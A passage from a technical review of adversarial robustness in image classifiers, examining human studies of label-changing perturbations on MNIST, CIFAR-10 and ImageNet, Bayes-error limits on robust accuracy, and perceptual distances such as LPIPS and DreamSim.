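| Altered, kept similar | 79% | 3.98 |
| Altered, made dissimilar | 36% | 3.04 |

People clearly could no longer recognize the original label in the last group, but it is less clear that they saw a different class instead. They had to choose a class even if they could not make out the picture, and the study reports how often their answers matched the original label, not how often they agreed on a new one. Their lower confidence suggests that many of the images were hard to read. There is much better evidence of a new label for the MNIST digits that Sharif and colleagues edited by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels. Only 3% of answers matched the original label, but confidence stayed high, at 4.19.

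The CIFAR-10 result therefore shows that changes of 0.1 can destroy the original label, which is already a problem for a test that counts only that label as correct. It does not establish that ε\*(x) is below 0.1, because Tramèr and colleagues' definition ignores pictures that nobody can label. They also cite work by Tsipras and colleagues in which perturbations of 32/255 (0.125) gradually turn images of one CIFAR-10 class into another. That is more than 0.106 but well below 0.212, the distance between the closest training images.

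None of these examples casts doubt on the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, which is less than a third of the limit Sharif and colleagues used. They note that smaller perturbations might not fool people.

### The cat and the shower curtain

The ImageNet example is weaker. Tramèr and colleagues cite a shower curtain perturbation of size 16/255 (0.063) applied to an image of a cat. If it really changed the image's true label, the change would fall inside the radius of 0.090 for Restricted ImageNet.

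The picture comes from Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. They added wavy patterns of the kind computer graphics artists use for textures such as wood and marble, with a limit of 16/256. Before the change, the classifier gave "tabby" a probability of 70.6%. Afterwards its answer was "shower curtain" at 23.6%, followed by "tabby" at 15.7% and "tiger cat" at 12.2%, so the two cat classes together still had a higher probability than "shower curtain".

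Co and colleagues assumed that people would still see a cat, and they present the image as an ordinary adversarial example. Their other results fit that view. Individual noise patterns caused errors on at least 40% of images across four classifiers, and one faint pattern is unlikely to change what so many different photographs show. The experiment measured a sensitivity error and gives no evidence of a label-changing perturbation at 16/255, although the pattern may well remind people of a printed curtain.

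The measurement for Restricted ImageNet does not carry over to the full dataset either, where the smallest distance could be above or below 0.180. Full ImageNet has far more images and splits broad classes such as "cat" into finer ones, and at a fixed resolution both differences can only reduce the smallest distance or leave it unchanged. ImageNet's label errors could reduce it further, as the duplicates labelled both cat and dog did. Using the photographs at their original resolution could increase it, because shrinking two photographs to 64 × 64 by averaging neighbouring pixels can never increase their ℓ∞ distance.

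The table's attack radius of 0.005 is also unusually small for ImageNet, less than a third of the common limit of 4/255 (about 0.016). But half the measured distance of 0.180 is still more than five times that limit.

### Limits derived from overlapping classes

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) reach almost the opposite conclusion from Yang and colleagues. They argue that classes overlap, and that the overlap limits how robust any classifier can be. They start from the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on unaltered data. It is above zero whenever the same input can belong to more than one class.

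Requiring robustness can raise the minimum error above the Bayes error, because a classifier must give the right answer throughout the neighbourhood of each image. Suppose the inputs are numbers, with class A spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class B from 1 to 2, so the Bayes error is zero. If perturbations can be as large as 0.1, a classifier that switches class at 1 fails on every input between 0.9 and 1.1, which is 10% of the data, and no other classifier does better. If class B instead runs from 1.3 to 2.3, the gap is more than twice the perturbation size, and a classifier can have zero error under these perturbations, as the r-separation theorem predicts.

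The two papers differ mainly over whether real classes have gaps between them. Zhang and Sun model each class's distribution with *kernel density estimation*, which places a smooth bump of probability on every training image and adds the bumps together. They spread each distribution over the permitted perturbations (a convolution) and calculate how much of the data falls where classes meet. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, they find that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy. The best published result they cite is 62.84%, from 2023.

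The overlap in this estimate comes from the bumps, which fill the space between images. It cannot come from the CIFAR-10 training images themselves, because the closest two from different classes are 0.212 apart, or 27 times the perturbation limit. The training images are so sparse in 3,072 dimensions that the estimate is likely to depend heavily on the width of the bumps. Zhang and Sun's maximum robust accuracy of 67.49% is meant to hold for every classifier, yet the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a measured robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, a perturbation limit four times as large. The measured figure is only an upper bound on that model's robust accuracy, so it does not strictly refute the 67.49% maximum, but it makes that maximum look too low.

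In response to the separation result, Zhang and Sun argue that photographs lose information, so some labels are bound to be uncertain. They show a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. They also point to CIFAR-10H, a relabelled version of CIFAR-10 in which annotators disagreed about more than a third of the images.

This is a fair objection to treating each dataset label as certain, and measuring distances between images does not resolve it. However, annotators can disagree about an image even when no other class is nearby. If nine people out of ten see a cat, the true label in the sense used here is still "cat", and it may remain so under every small perturbation. Zhang and Sun's theory is stricter, because under one of their theorems an image with any label uncertainty counts as a robustness failure, even if the best classifier would nearly always get it right.

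The limit on robust accuracy is much higher if a classifier is allowed a few failures around each image. In *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, Zhang and Sun (2024) study *probabilistic robust accuracy*, which requires a classifier to label the original image correctly and give the same label to all but a share κ of randomly perturbed copies. With κ = 0.1, the limit is more than 27 percentage points higher than for ordinary robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The best method they tested reached about 91% on CIFAR-10, within 0.2 points of the estimated limit.

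The reason is geometric. Zhang and Sun prove that if the best possible classifier passes this test at an image, its answer is certain to be constant only within a smaller ℓ∞ radius of

ε(1 − (2κ)^(1/n)),

where n is the number of values in the image. With κ = 0.1, this is 0.55ε for n = 2 but only about ε/1,900 for a CIFAR-10 image, where n = 3,072. A ball that small rarely reaches another class.

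Probabilistic robustness also allows a classifier to respond to unsafe perturbations. Random noise almost never produces a pineapple over a goldfinch, so a classifier can change its answer when a pineapple does appear and still pass the test. For the same reason, the test provides little evidence about whether the classifier handles such changes correctly.

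## People relabelling altered images

Datasets contain few pictures that lie between two classes, so distances between the images in them cannot show where a true label changes. Some researchers have therefore made in-between pictures and asked people to label them. People often see a different digit after a handwritten one is perturbed within a published robustness limit. A small study of CIFAR-10 suggests that, even at the usual limit, the standard attack can alter an image so that its original label no longer applies. For larger photographs, people's answers have changed most clearly under perturbations well above the usual limits.

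### Different pictures with identical scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for pictures that people would put in different classes but that a network could not tell apart. They built an ImageNet classifier in which every step is reversible. It turns the numbers in an image into an equally long list of output values, and running it backwards from any such list produces an image. Only a thousand of these values, the class scores, determine the predicted class.

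Researchers combined the class scores of one photograph with the values the network ignored when classifying another, then ran the reversible network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first. The network misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 30.4% for the widely used ResNet-18. A search that adjusted pixels step by step also found pictures with nearly matching scores for ResNet-152, which is not reversible.

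Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. Once the scores predict the training labels well, using further evidence about the class barely reduces this loss, so that evidence can remain in the ignored values. To address this, they add a second classifier, trained to predict the label from the ignored values, and train the network to make those predictions fail. If the ignored values end up with no information about the label, the scores must contain all of it. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that this remains true when the data change, under certain assumptions about the change.

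In a 2019 follow-up, Jacobsen and colleagues used an artificial task to show that one flaw can cause both invariance and sensitivity errors. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the true label is the sphere it lies on. A classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates gets nearly every ordinary test point right.

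An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and enlarge the ten ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere. This changes the true label without changing the classifier's prediction. Starting on the outer sphere, the attacker can shrink the 490 coordinates that the classifier uses and enlarge the other ten to compensate, so that the point stays on the outer sphere but is classified as inner. A search for sensitivity errors among inner points would find none.

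The perturbations in the ImageNet experiment had no size limit. Tramèr and colleagues point out that without one, invariance errors in a classifier's final answer are trivial to find. If a classifier mistakes an ordinary 3 for an 8, replacing a real 8 with that 3 changes the true label but not the classifier's answer. They therefore looked for label-changing perturbations within the size limits used in robustness tests.

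### Turning an 8 into a 3

Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that turns one MNIST digit into another while changing as few pixels as possible. The program never consults the classifiers under test, so the same altered digits can test any of them. Given an image of an 8, it works as follows:

1. It collects the training images of every other digit, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
2. It makes many versions of each one by rotating it by up to 20 degrees, shifting it by up to 6 of the image's 28 pixels, slanting it by up to 20% and resizing it by up to 50%. These changes should not alter which digit people see.
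3. It picks the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the paper's example this is a 3, now lined up with the 8.
4. It marks the pixels at which the two images differ by more than half the range from black to white, and sorts the marked pixels into clusters. The example has three clusters, only one of which matters for turning the 8 into a 3.
5. It applies every combination of clusters to the 8, which gives eight candidates in the example. A generative network, trained to produce digits, scores how plausible each candidate is as an image of a particular digit, and the program uses these scores to choose one.

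Removing the unnecessary clusters halves the number of changed pixels on average. The successful examples differ from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

The ℓ∞ version is simpler because the limit applies to each pixel separately. The program finds a nearby image of a chosen target digit, such as a 7 or a 4 when it starts from a 1, then moves each pixel towards its value in that image by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One author also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit, until each seemed to show a different digit.

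### What people saw

Forty people labelled 100 digits each. Half of the digits were unaltered, and the rest were a random selection of altered ones. In the table, a label counts as changed if at least 70% agreed on a new digit.

| Images | Label changed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| ℓ0, by program | 55% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.4, by program | 37% |
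| ℓ∞ limit 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

Two of the figures for the program may be slightly too high. Tramèr and colleagues report that 55 of the ℓ0 images received a new label, 34 kept the old one and 18 produced no consensus, but these add up to 107 images instead of 100. In the 2019 version of the study, Jacobsen and colleagues give the first number as 48, which brings the total to 100. They also count 14 changed labels for the ℓ∞ program at 0.3, although their table gives 21%. The larger numbers may include images for which a new digit was only the most common answer, since that looser rule is used in both papers to test classifiers.

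The success rate for handmade digits rises steeply between limits of 0.3 and 0.4, probably because MNIST pixels are nearly all black (0) or white (1). With a limit of 0.3, the old strokes keep a brightness of at least 0.7, while new strokes on a black background reach at most 0.3. With a limit of 0.4, the old strokes can fall to 0.6 and the new ones can rise to 0.4, so the two are much harder to tell apart. With the same limit, the program changed only 37% of labels. That figure is a poor estimate of how many digits have a label-changing perturbation within 0.4, and the true share is probably much higher.

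### How classifiers answered

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several classifiers on the program's altered digits, using only those that people saw as a different digit from the original. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with people.

| Classifier | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 limit 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
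| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The Binary-ABS defence rounds each pixel to black or white before classifying the image. Rounding removes any change of less than 0.5 to a pixel that was fully black or white, including changes that people can see clearly. The defence has a measured robust accuracy of 60% at the 0.4 limit, but its label matched people's for only 8% of the digits whose label had changed within that limit.

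Some of these percentages come from very few images. At 0.3, the undefended classifier's 33% is 7 of 21 digits. Its lead also depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 version, the baseline network agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 digits and none of the ℓ∞ ones, so it did no better than some of the robust models. The robust models' ℓ0 results are the same in both papers, which suggests the difference comes from the undefended network.

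Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence by training networks with the same architecture under different ℓ∞ limits. The larger the limit, the less often a network agreed with people about digits whose label had changed. Even a limit below 0.1 reduced agreement. Since the networks differ only in how they were trained, this comparison does not depend on the choice of baseline.

The robustness gained from training largely disappeared just beyond the training limit. A network trained with a limit of 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, and one trained at 0.3 had only 7% at 0.4. But the network trained at 0.2 still made more invariance errors than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more, so a cautious training limit does not prevent invariance errors on larger changes.

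### What a certificate proves

One of the classifiers was certified, meaning its developers had proved that, for at least 87% of MNIST test images, it gives the original label to every image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. On all 100 digits that the program altered within this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

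A classifier that never changed its answer would have scored about the same. People saw a new digit in 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones, so the original label was still right for the other 63% and 12%. The low scores therefore result directly from the stability that the certificate guarantees.

The proof is valid, as Tramèr and colleagues stress, but like robust accuracy, it concerns whether the classifier's prediction is stable, not whether it is correct. To prove correctness, researchers would also have to prove that the true label stays the same throughout the radius.

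A person designed each edit to change the label, so the 12% does not measure accuracy on typical altered digits. Random noise of the same size would rarely turn one digit into another.

### Training against both errors

If people can supply the new labels, a network can learn from label-changing examples directly. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They used Tramèr and colleagues' program to make 500 altered digits and asked ten people to label them, taking the most common answer for each as its new label. They then trained a small network on these digits, either during or after ordinary adversarial training.

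The table shows accuracy on unaltered test digits, on 100 digits attacked by PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, and on 100 digits that Tramèr's team edited by hand. For the hand-edited digits, the correct label is the one people gave.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD attack | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then label-changing digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
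| Both at the same time | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adding the label-changing digits afterwards undid much of the network's robustness to PGD. Training on both kinds at once gave a better compromise, but the ordinary network was still better on edited digits and the adversarially trained one was still better against PGD. Rauter and colleagues calculated that the combined network has the highest overall accuracy if between 43% and 90% of attacks are label-changing.

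When Rauter and colleagues used the program's own labels instead of people's, further training reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits to 7.9%. The experiment used only 500 label-changing digits and one network design, and the results fluctuated during training. At one point the combined network reached 87% accuracy against PGD and 76% on edited digits, but choosing that point by its test results may make the method look better than it is.

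### CIFAR-10 photographs that fooled people

The digit program depends on aligning images and comparing them pixel by pixel, which works poorly for photographs. For photographs, researchers usually attack a robust network and check whether the resulting images also mislead people.

Bartoldson and colleagues relabelled the images that their own CIFAR-10 model, the one with the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench, misclassified under attack. Under AutoAttack with the usual limit of 8/255, the model labelled 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly and 2,629 incorrectly, including 632 that it misclassified even without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, chose one of the ten classes for each of the 2,629 images and rated their confidence as low or high. The people worked in their own time over several days and later labelled the unaltered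 versions too.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence. Without the second condition, they would have rejected images in which only one person could clearly see the right object. Under this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

In 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In one example, the attack had made a horse look like a different animal. The other invalid images were ambiguous, with no clearly visible object of the right class.

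The only direct evidence of a new label comes from the roughly 3% of test images that most labellers misread in the same way as the network. This evidence is also weaker than the evidence for digits, because "most" can mean two of the three labellers, and all three worked on the project.

The share of CIFAR-10 images that have some unsafe perturbation within 8/255 could be higher or lower than this. AutoAttack searches for images that fool a network, and it stops when it finds one. A search for images that fool people might succeed on many of the 7,371 images left out of the study. But a larger panel might recognise the original object in some of the 727.

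### How the 90% estimate works

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how accurately people would label the whole attacked test set of 10,000 images. They assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. Among the other 2,629, the three people got an average of about 1,675 (64%) right. Adding these gives 9,046 correct labels, or the published estimate of 90.46%. The same calculation for GPT-4, which got 1,160 of the 2,629 right, gives 85.31%.

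The assumption about the 7,371 images is generous. If people mislabelled 2% of them, the estimate would fall by about 1.5 points. However, the attack caused only part of the gap between 90.46% and 100%. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on their unaltered versions, so they must also have mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered ones. These errors account for roughly a third of the gap.

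Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar ceiling by a different route. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results. For training images of ideal quality, it predicts a loss of

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A network with 316 million parameters and 100 million ideal images would have a loss of about 0.68. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, and the loss approaches 0.48.

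To convert this loss to accuracy, they fitted a straight line to their networks' results, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, where L is the loss. At a loss of 0.48, the line gives 89.8%, very close to the human estimate. They conclude that a network cannot reach 100% on this benchmark because some attacked images no longer match their labels. Even reaching the human level by scaling alone would take around 10^30 calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

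The close match is partly luck. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a second formula, in which the loss levels off at 0.52, and the same straight line then gives 86.8%. Both figures are extrapolated far beyond the best network's result. The human estimate applies to images made to fool that particular network. An attack on a stronger network would produce different images, which might mislead people more often. Both estimates put the ceiling below 100%, but they don't establish that it is 90%.

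Removing the 727 invalid images from the test set raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Most of the model's failures are on the remaining images, so its main problem is still excessive sensitivity to changes after which at least some people can see the original object.

### Larger photographs and short viewing times

The true label depends on what people see when they have time to look. Several studies of larger photographs instead used short viewing times, which can cause errors that people correct on a second look.

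Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that perturbations that fooled many different networks also influenced people who had little time to respond. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, these perturbations generally did not reduce accuracy when people had enough time, so the perturbations are safe by the definition used here. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report that subtle perturbations affect people's choices. But a perturbation can shift some answers without changing the label, if most people still recognise the original object.

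Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect by using robust networks to design the perturbations. They took 224 × 224 pixel photographs from the nine animal classes of Restricted ImageNet and altered each one within a chosen ℓ2 limit, using a PGD attack on a network. Online, 119 people classified the altered photographs. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen and then nine buttons, with no time limit for choosing.

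People's answers hardly changed when the attack used an ordinary network. But when it used a network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class at a perturbation size of 30. In a second experiment, the attack aimed for a particular new class, and people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from random guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the new class, within the same limit, did not have this effect.

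Gaziv and colleagues estimate that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in ℓ2 norm, and that people can still recognise a photograph after a random perturbation of up to 30. But a perturbation of 30 in a carefully chosen direction can make a dog look like a bird.

However, the results provide little evidence about perturbations within the usual ImageNet limits. A perturbation of norm 30, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 20/255, five times the common limit of 4/255. For the most effective network, the chance that people chose the intended class passed 10% at a norm of about 9, above the largest norm that limit allows, 6.1.

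The effect was about the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so viewing time probably does not explain it. Gaziv and colleagues did not test unlimited viewing, though. Their averages do not show how many photographs would pass a 70% agreement rule. A 60% average could mean that everyone saw the new class in most photographs, or that people were divided over nearly all of them. The 90% figure also includes pictures in which people saw nothing clearly and had to guess.

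Forced-choice experiments have produced disputed results in this field before. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people can often predict which label a network will give to an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks was weak, varied greatly between people and images, and fell to near chance once they controlled for details such as the choice of images and the answer options. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features, such as colour.

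This objection applies less to Gaziv and colleagues. Their participants had the same nine options in every condition, yet perturbations from an ordinary network did not steer their answers. So the choice format alone cannot explain the 60% rate, although it may have raised it. The experiment would still be more convincing if participants could answer "none of these" and look at each image for as long as they wanted.

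More recent work suggests the same thing without asking people for labels. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used networks to predict brain responses to photographs, including responses in an area that responds strongly to faces, and searched for small perturbations that changed the predicted response. Perturbations designed with ordinary networks often failed to affect other models, while those designed with robust networks carried over and changed the images in meaningful ways. McNeal and Ratan Murty propose to test these predictions about the brain in future experiments.

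### Training without labels for the altered images

Adversarial training can also produce images that no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image of a horse that looked like either a dog or a horse after the ten-step PGD attack they use in training. Training still used the label "horse". Asking people to check such images is impractical because training generates new ones at every step.

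Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tried to separate the two kinds of perturbation automatically. They wanted a network that is robust on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, twice the usual limit. Judging by eye, they found that some attacks of that size leave the object easy to recognise, while others make a frog look partly like a deer. Ordinary adversarial training trains the network to answer "frog" in both cases. When they doubled the limit in one standard version of adversarial training, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81.1% to 64.9%.

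Their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, sorts perturbations by how it makes them. To get label-changing ones, it runs a PGD attack with a large limit on the network it is training. Attacks on robust networks tend to add features of another class, so the method treats the results as partly label-changing and uses the network's own prediction as a substitute for a person's answer. To get label-preserving ones, it searches for the perturbation that maximises

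L(x + δ) − λ · LPIPS(x, x + δ),

where L is the classification loss and LPIPS is a perceptual distance computed from a network's features. The penalty λ discourages changes that people would notice. Addepalli and colleagues recommend the smallest λ that keeps the original label for most images.

Training begins with perturbations of up to 4/255, and the limit later rises steadily to 16/255. Until it reaches 12/255, the method treats every perturbation as safe. After that, it alternates between the two kinds. For a label-preserving perturbation, the network's target is its own prediction for the unaltered image. For a label-changing one, the target is a mixture,

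α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ′),

where f gives the predicted class probabilities and δ′ is a perturbation at least as large as the one in training. Suppose the network gives an unaltered image a 90% probability of being a frog and 10% of being a deer, and gives the heavily altered version 20% and 80%. With α = 0.8, the target is 76% frog and 24% deer. The network learns to become less certain as the frog begins to look like a deer, and nobody has to decide exactly where the label changes.

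On CIFAR-10, the method was more robust than adversarial weight perturbation, the leading earlier method that used no extra training data. With the same large network, the two methods had almost identical accuracy on unaltered images, at 85.3% and 85.4%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 56.2% to 58.0%. At 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues used two attacks that do not rely on the network's gradients, because such attacks tend to leave the true label unchanged. Robust accuracy under these attacks rose from 30.9% to 35.3%. Accuracy on common corruptions rose by about one point on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

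It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from separating the two kinds of perturbation. In tests with a smaller network, Addepalli and colleagues removed both the perceptual penalty and the mixed targets.

| Version | Unaltered | Gradient attack, 8/255 | Gradient-free attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.2% | 51.4% | 31.2% |
| Without penalty or mixed targets | 77.2% | 50.5% | 32.0% |
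| Earlier method | 80.5% | 50.1% | 28.5% |

The stripped-down version was slightly more robust at 16/255 than the full method. Most of the gain over the earlier method at that limit must therefore come from other parts of the training, such as the gradual increase in the limit. The separation mainly adds three points of accuracy on unaltered images. This fits the theory, since a network that is no longer trained to label a deer-like image as a frog can place its boundary between the two classes more accurately.

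The method's sorting rule also has not been tested directly with people. Addepalli and colleagues looked at example images to judge which attacks preserve the label, and assumed that all perturbations within 8/255 do. Later results from Bartoldson and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption, at least for attacks on very robust networks.

Addepalli and colleagues also noticed that how large a perturbation must be to change an image's label seems to depend on the image's contrast. In their examples, low-contrast images took on a new appearance under perturbations that left high-contrast ones easy to recognise. Their method also improved most on the earlier one for high-contrast images, where more large perturbations are likely to be safe.

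## Perceptual distances learned from human judgements

Using a perceptual distance takes less work than asking people to label every altered image. People compare a sample of images once, and a neural network trained on their answers can then score any number of new pairs. These distances match people's sense of similarity much better than pixel norms do. However, people were asked which images look alike, not whether two images show the same class.

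### Comparing features instead of pixels

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer produces a grid of locations, with a list of numbers at each location. These numbers, called features, record how strongly patterns such as edges, textures or object parts appear there. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, used them to define LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). The distance between images x and x′ is

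d(x, x′) = Σ over layers l of (1/(H_l W_l)) · Σ over locations of ‖w_l ⊙ (y_l − y′_l)‖₂²

Here H_l × W_l is the size of the layer's grid, y_l and y′_l are the two images' feature lists at one location, each scaled to length 1, and w_l holds one weight per feature. ⊙ means multiplying two lists element by element.

Suppose a network has one layer with a single location and two features. One image gives the features (3, 4) and another gives (4, 3). Scaled to length 1, these become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights set to 1, the distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the second weight is 0, the distance falls to 0.04.

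Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements to fit the weights and test the result. People saw a 64 × 64 pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the output of image-processing programs. The table shows how often each method agreed with people's choices, averaged over six test sets. Random guessing would score 50%.

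| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm | 63.2% |
| SSIM, a standard score of structural similarity | 63.1% |
| AlexNet features, all weights equal | 68.9% |
| AlexNet features, weights fitted to judgements (LPIPS) | 69.8% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement over the ℓ2 norm comes from the features of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Fitting the weights to human judgements adds less than a point. Adjusting the whole network to the judgements increased agreement on distortions like those in the training data, but slightly reduced it on the output of real image-processing programs.

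A rule can match people's choices more often than another person does. If four out of five people prefer the left patch, two people chosen at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a rule that always picks the left patch agrees with 80% of people.

Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly so that people would judge low-level appearance instead of what the picture shows. That makes sense for measuring image quality, but it means the judgements contain little information about classes.

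### Tuning on whole images

*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) collected judgements of whole images that differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. The researchers used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to make 100,000 sets of three images. The images in each set came from one prompt that named a category, such as an ImageNet class. People chose which of two images was more similar to the third. Over ten rounds, the researchers discarded sets on which people disagreed and kept 20,019, each with at least six unanimous votes.

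DreamSim joins the features of three large vision networks, DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, into one vector f(x). The distance between two images is 1 − cos(f(x), f(x′)), which is zero when their vectors point in the same direction. Tuning uses pairs of images that people have compared with a reference, and applies a penalty unless the image people judged more similar is closer to the reference by at least 0.05. If that image is at distance 0.28 and the other is at 0.30, the gap is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.03. Tuning adjusts the equivalent of about 0.67% of each network's parameters.

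On test sets of three, agreement with people was as follows.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel measure | 57.1% |
| LPIPS | 70.7% |
| DINO alone, untuned | 90.1% |
| All three networks, untuned | 90.8% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% |

DreamSim's 96.2% isn't comparable with the 69.8% that LPIPS scored on small patches, because Fu and colleagues kept only the image sets on which all raters agreed, a fifth of the total.

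Each set of images in DreamSim's tuning data came from one prompt, so people almost never had to choose between an image of the same class and one of a different class. Tuning even reduced agreement with people on THINGS, a collection of judgements about which kinds of object are alike. But DreamSim retains a lot of information about classes. When Fu and colleagues classified images by their nearest neighbours, DreamSim beat the other distances they tested on ObjectNet, a dataset of photographs of everyday objects, and roughly matched DINO on 100 ImageNet classes.

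### The neural perceptual threat model

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, turned LPIPS into a threat model. They start from an ideal distance d\*(x, x′), which measures how different two images look to people. If it is below some threshold, people can't tell the images apart. Nobody can compute d\*, so they replace it with a distance d, the square root of the LPIPS formula with all weights set to 1. The *neural perceptual threat model* permits every perturbation δ with

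d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε.

The target is therefore the set of changes that people do not notice, which is narrower than the set of safe perturbations. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a visible patch added to a photograph can leave its class unchanged, but they deliberately exclude such changes.

Their strongest attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), searches for the altered image x̃ that maximises

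M(x̃) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε).

M is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, so a positive M means the classifier is wrong. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows as the excess grows. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the result exceeds the limit, for up to five rounds. If the final image still exceeds the limit, the attack moves it back within the limit.

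*Perceptual adversarial training* (PAT) uses a faster version of this attack during training. This version raises λ from 1 to 10 in a single run and skips the final correction, so some training images exceed the limit. The distance can come from a separate network such as AlexNet, or from the classifier being trained, in which case the distance changes as the classifier learns.

### Which changes people notice

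Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS tracks what people notice by showing online participants pairs made up of a photograph and an altered version of it. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second gap between the two, and participants said whether the images were the same or different. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven types of attack at three strengths. When shown two identical images, participants called them different 4.1% of the time.

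People noticed ℓ∞ attacks in 11% of pairs at the common ImageNet limit of 4/255, and in 39% at 8/255. Across the attacks, the average LPIPS distance correlated with the share of pairs that people called different (r = 0.94). This correlation is between averages over many images, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a change to a particular image.

Changes made under the same LPIPS limit can also differ considerably in how visible they are. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed 27% of LPA's changes but only 9% of those from PPGD, a perceptual version of PGD. PPGD doesn't always use the full limit, which may explain part of the difference.

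### Robustness to unfamiliar attacks

A network trained against one kind of perturbation often fails against another. Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, against five attacks not used in training. One attack limited the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, one limited its ℓ2 norm, one shifted parts of the image slightly (the spatial attack), one changed colours, and one altered the frequency components that JPEG files store. The "all five" column gives the share of images that the network classified correctly under all five attacks.

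| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | Spatial | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
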